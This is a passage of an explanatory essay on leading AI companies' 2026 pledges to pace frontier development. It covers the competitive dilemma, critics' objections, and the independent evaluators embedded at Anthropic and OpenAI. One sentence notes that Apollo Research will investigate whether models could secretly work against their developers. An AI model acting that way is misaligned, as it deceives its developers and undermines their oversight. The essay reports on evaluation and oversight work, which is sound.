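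Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting" and that progress would still seem fast. In the same essay, he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The promise and the warning both depend on AI soon becoming extremely powerful, so a reader who accepts the warning also accepts much of the promise. Vinsel's point therefore holds here even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

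The response was unusually quick. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the last of three endorsements came nine hours after the essay. The endorsements brought in what he called the four biggest AI labs. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Meta did not join them.

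The three endorsements specified no maximum pace of development, so nobody could later prove that a company had exceeded it. Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could be a large sacrifice, but companies postpone going public for many reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much safety mattered in this decision.

### Why the companies say they can't stop alone

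In July, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answered that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A. B faces the same choice.

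| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

A is better off racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. An agreement alone doesn't help, because A could sign it and secretly race to get 4.

Inspectors can make cheating less attractive. Let *q* be the chance that they expose A's cheating early enough for B to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, to A. This is less than the 3 that A gets from keeping the agreement when *q* is above one-third, so even imperfect inspectors can make it sensible to keep an agreement. Amodei puts evaluators first for much the same reason, because nobody could verify a promise to slow down without them.

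The dilemma exists only if the companies really fear the outcome of a race. A company that considered the danger small might value racing together at 3.5 and would have no reason to want an agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems close to this position. On the day the July statement appeared, he said that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", even though his own chief scientist had signed the statement. He also had a commercial reason to object, since Meta had just backed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which companies cannot recall after release.

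Other critics suspect that large companies want rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". Big technology companies lobbied against a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of advanced models and made their developers liable, and the governor vetoed it. The bill might have burdened small rivals, so the companies' opposition fits better with a different suspicion, that they would rather talk about danger than accept binding limits.

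China is the hardest obstacle to a slowdown. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Amodei accepts that a slowdown among democracies can last only as long as their lead over China. If they led by six months, they could delay for at most six months before Chinese companies overtook them. President Trump rejected any slowdown for this reason and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

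The Chinese government called the talk of slowing down "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so a Chinese official could reasonably see his plan as a way to keep America ahead and distrust its terms. But a runaway swarm of agents would still endanger Chinese computers.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they wanted favourable regulation or to influence the election. But in a prisoner's dilemma, even a company that believes its own warnings keeps racing, so racing doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere. A better test is whether a company takes the steps it could take alone without losing the race.

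A company can also pause for a while. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and OpenAI cut off its researchers' access to the unreleased model involved. Sinofsky was therefore right about short pauses, and the coordination problem is a weaker excuse for refusing any pause than for refusing a year-long one.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic kept its most specific promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators received company equipment, desks and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to remove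 sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions.

In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

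A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to risk such findings. Anthropic's heavy redactions are a serious weakness in the arrangement, though. METR was allowed to describe the omissions in general terms, but readers still have to trust its judgement.

Independence is another difficulty. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine and that their pay should not depend on what they find. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which has had a partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to businesses. Accenture therefore appears not to meet the first condition.

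OpenAI took longer than Anthropic and offered less. On 16 November, it signed agreements with METR and three other outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic, because each group gets only the access it needs for particular questions. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

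Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which appeared before the OpenAI agreement, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on development decisions. Neither arrangement is known to let the evaluators delay a release. The deadlines the White House has since set under its accord concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls, not the speed of development.

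None of the published measurements shows a slowdown. In October, a month after Amodei's essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. In late November, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict unseen text, and METR calculated that the models' errors had been shrinking about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. These figures can't rule out a small change since September, because a decision to slow down would take months to appear in finished models.

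Anthropic also released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay and ten days before its shares began trading. This didn't break Amodei's promise, because he had said that progress would continue, and Anthropic limited Mythos to approved organisations. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company took longer over these models than it otherwise would have. The government caused the clearest delays of the year, before the September pledges. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

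Anthropic told investors in October that it would not slow frontier development by itself. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit evaluators but considers the other steps useless unless the whole industry takes part. This matches the essay, in which only the first step was unilateral. It also means that investors had no reason to expect Anthropic to give up sales to slow down unless its competitors or a government also acted.

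Anthropic could legally accept such a loss. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to ask whether the people who can pause a release could still do so after the company missed a revenue target.
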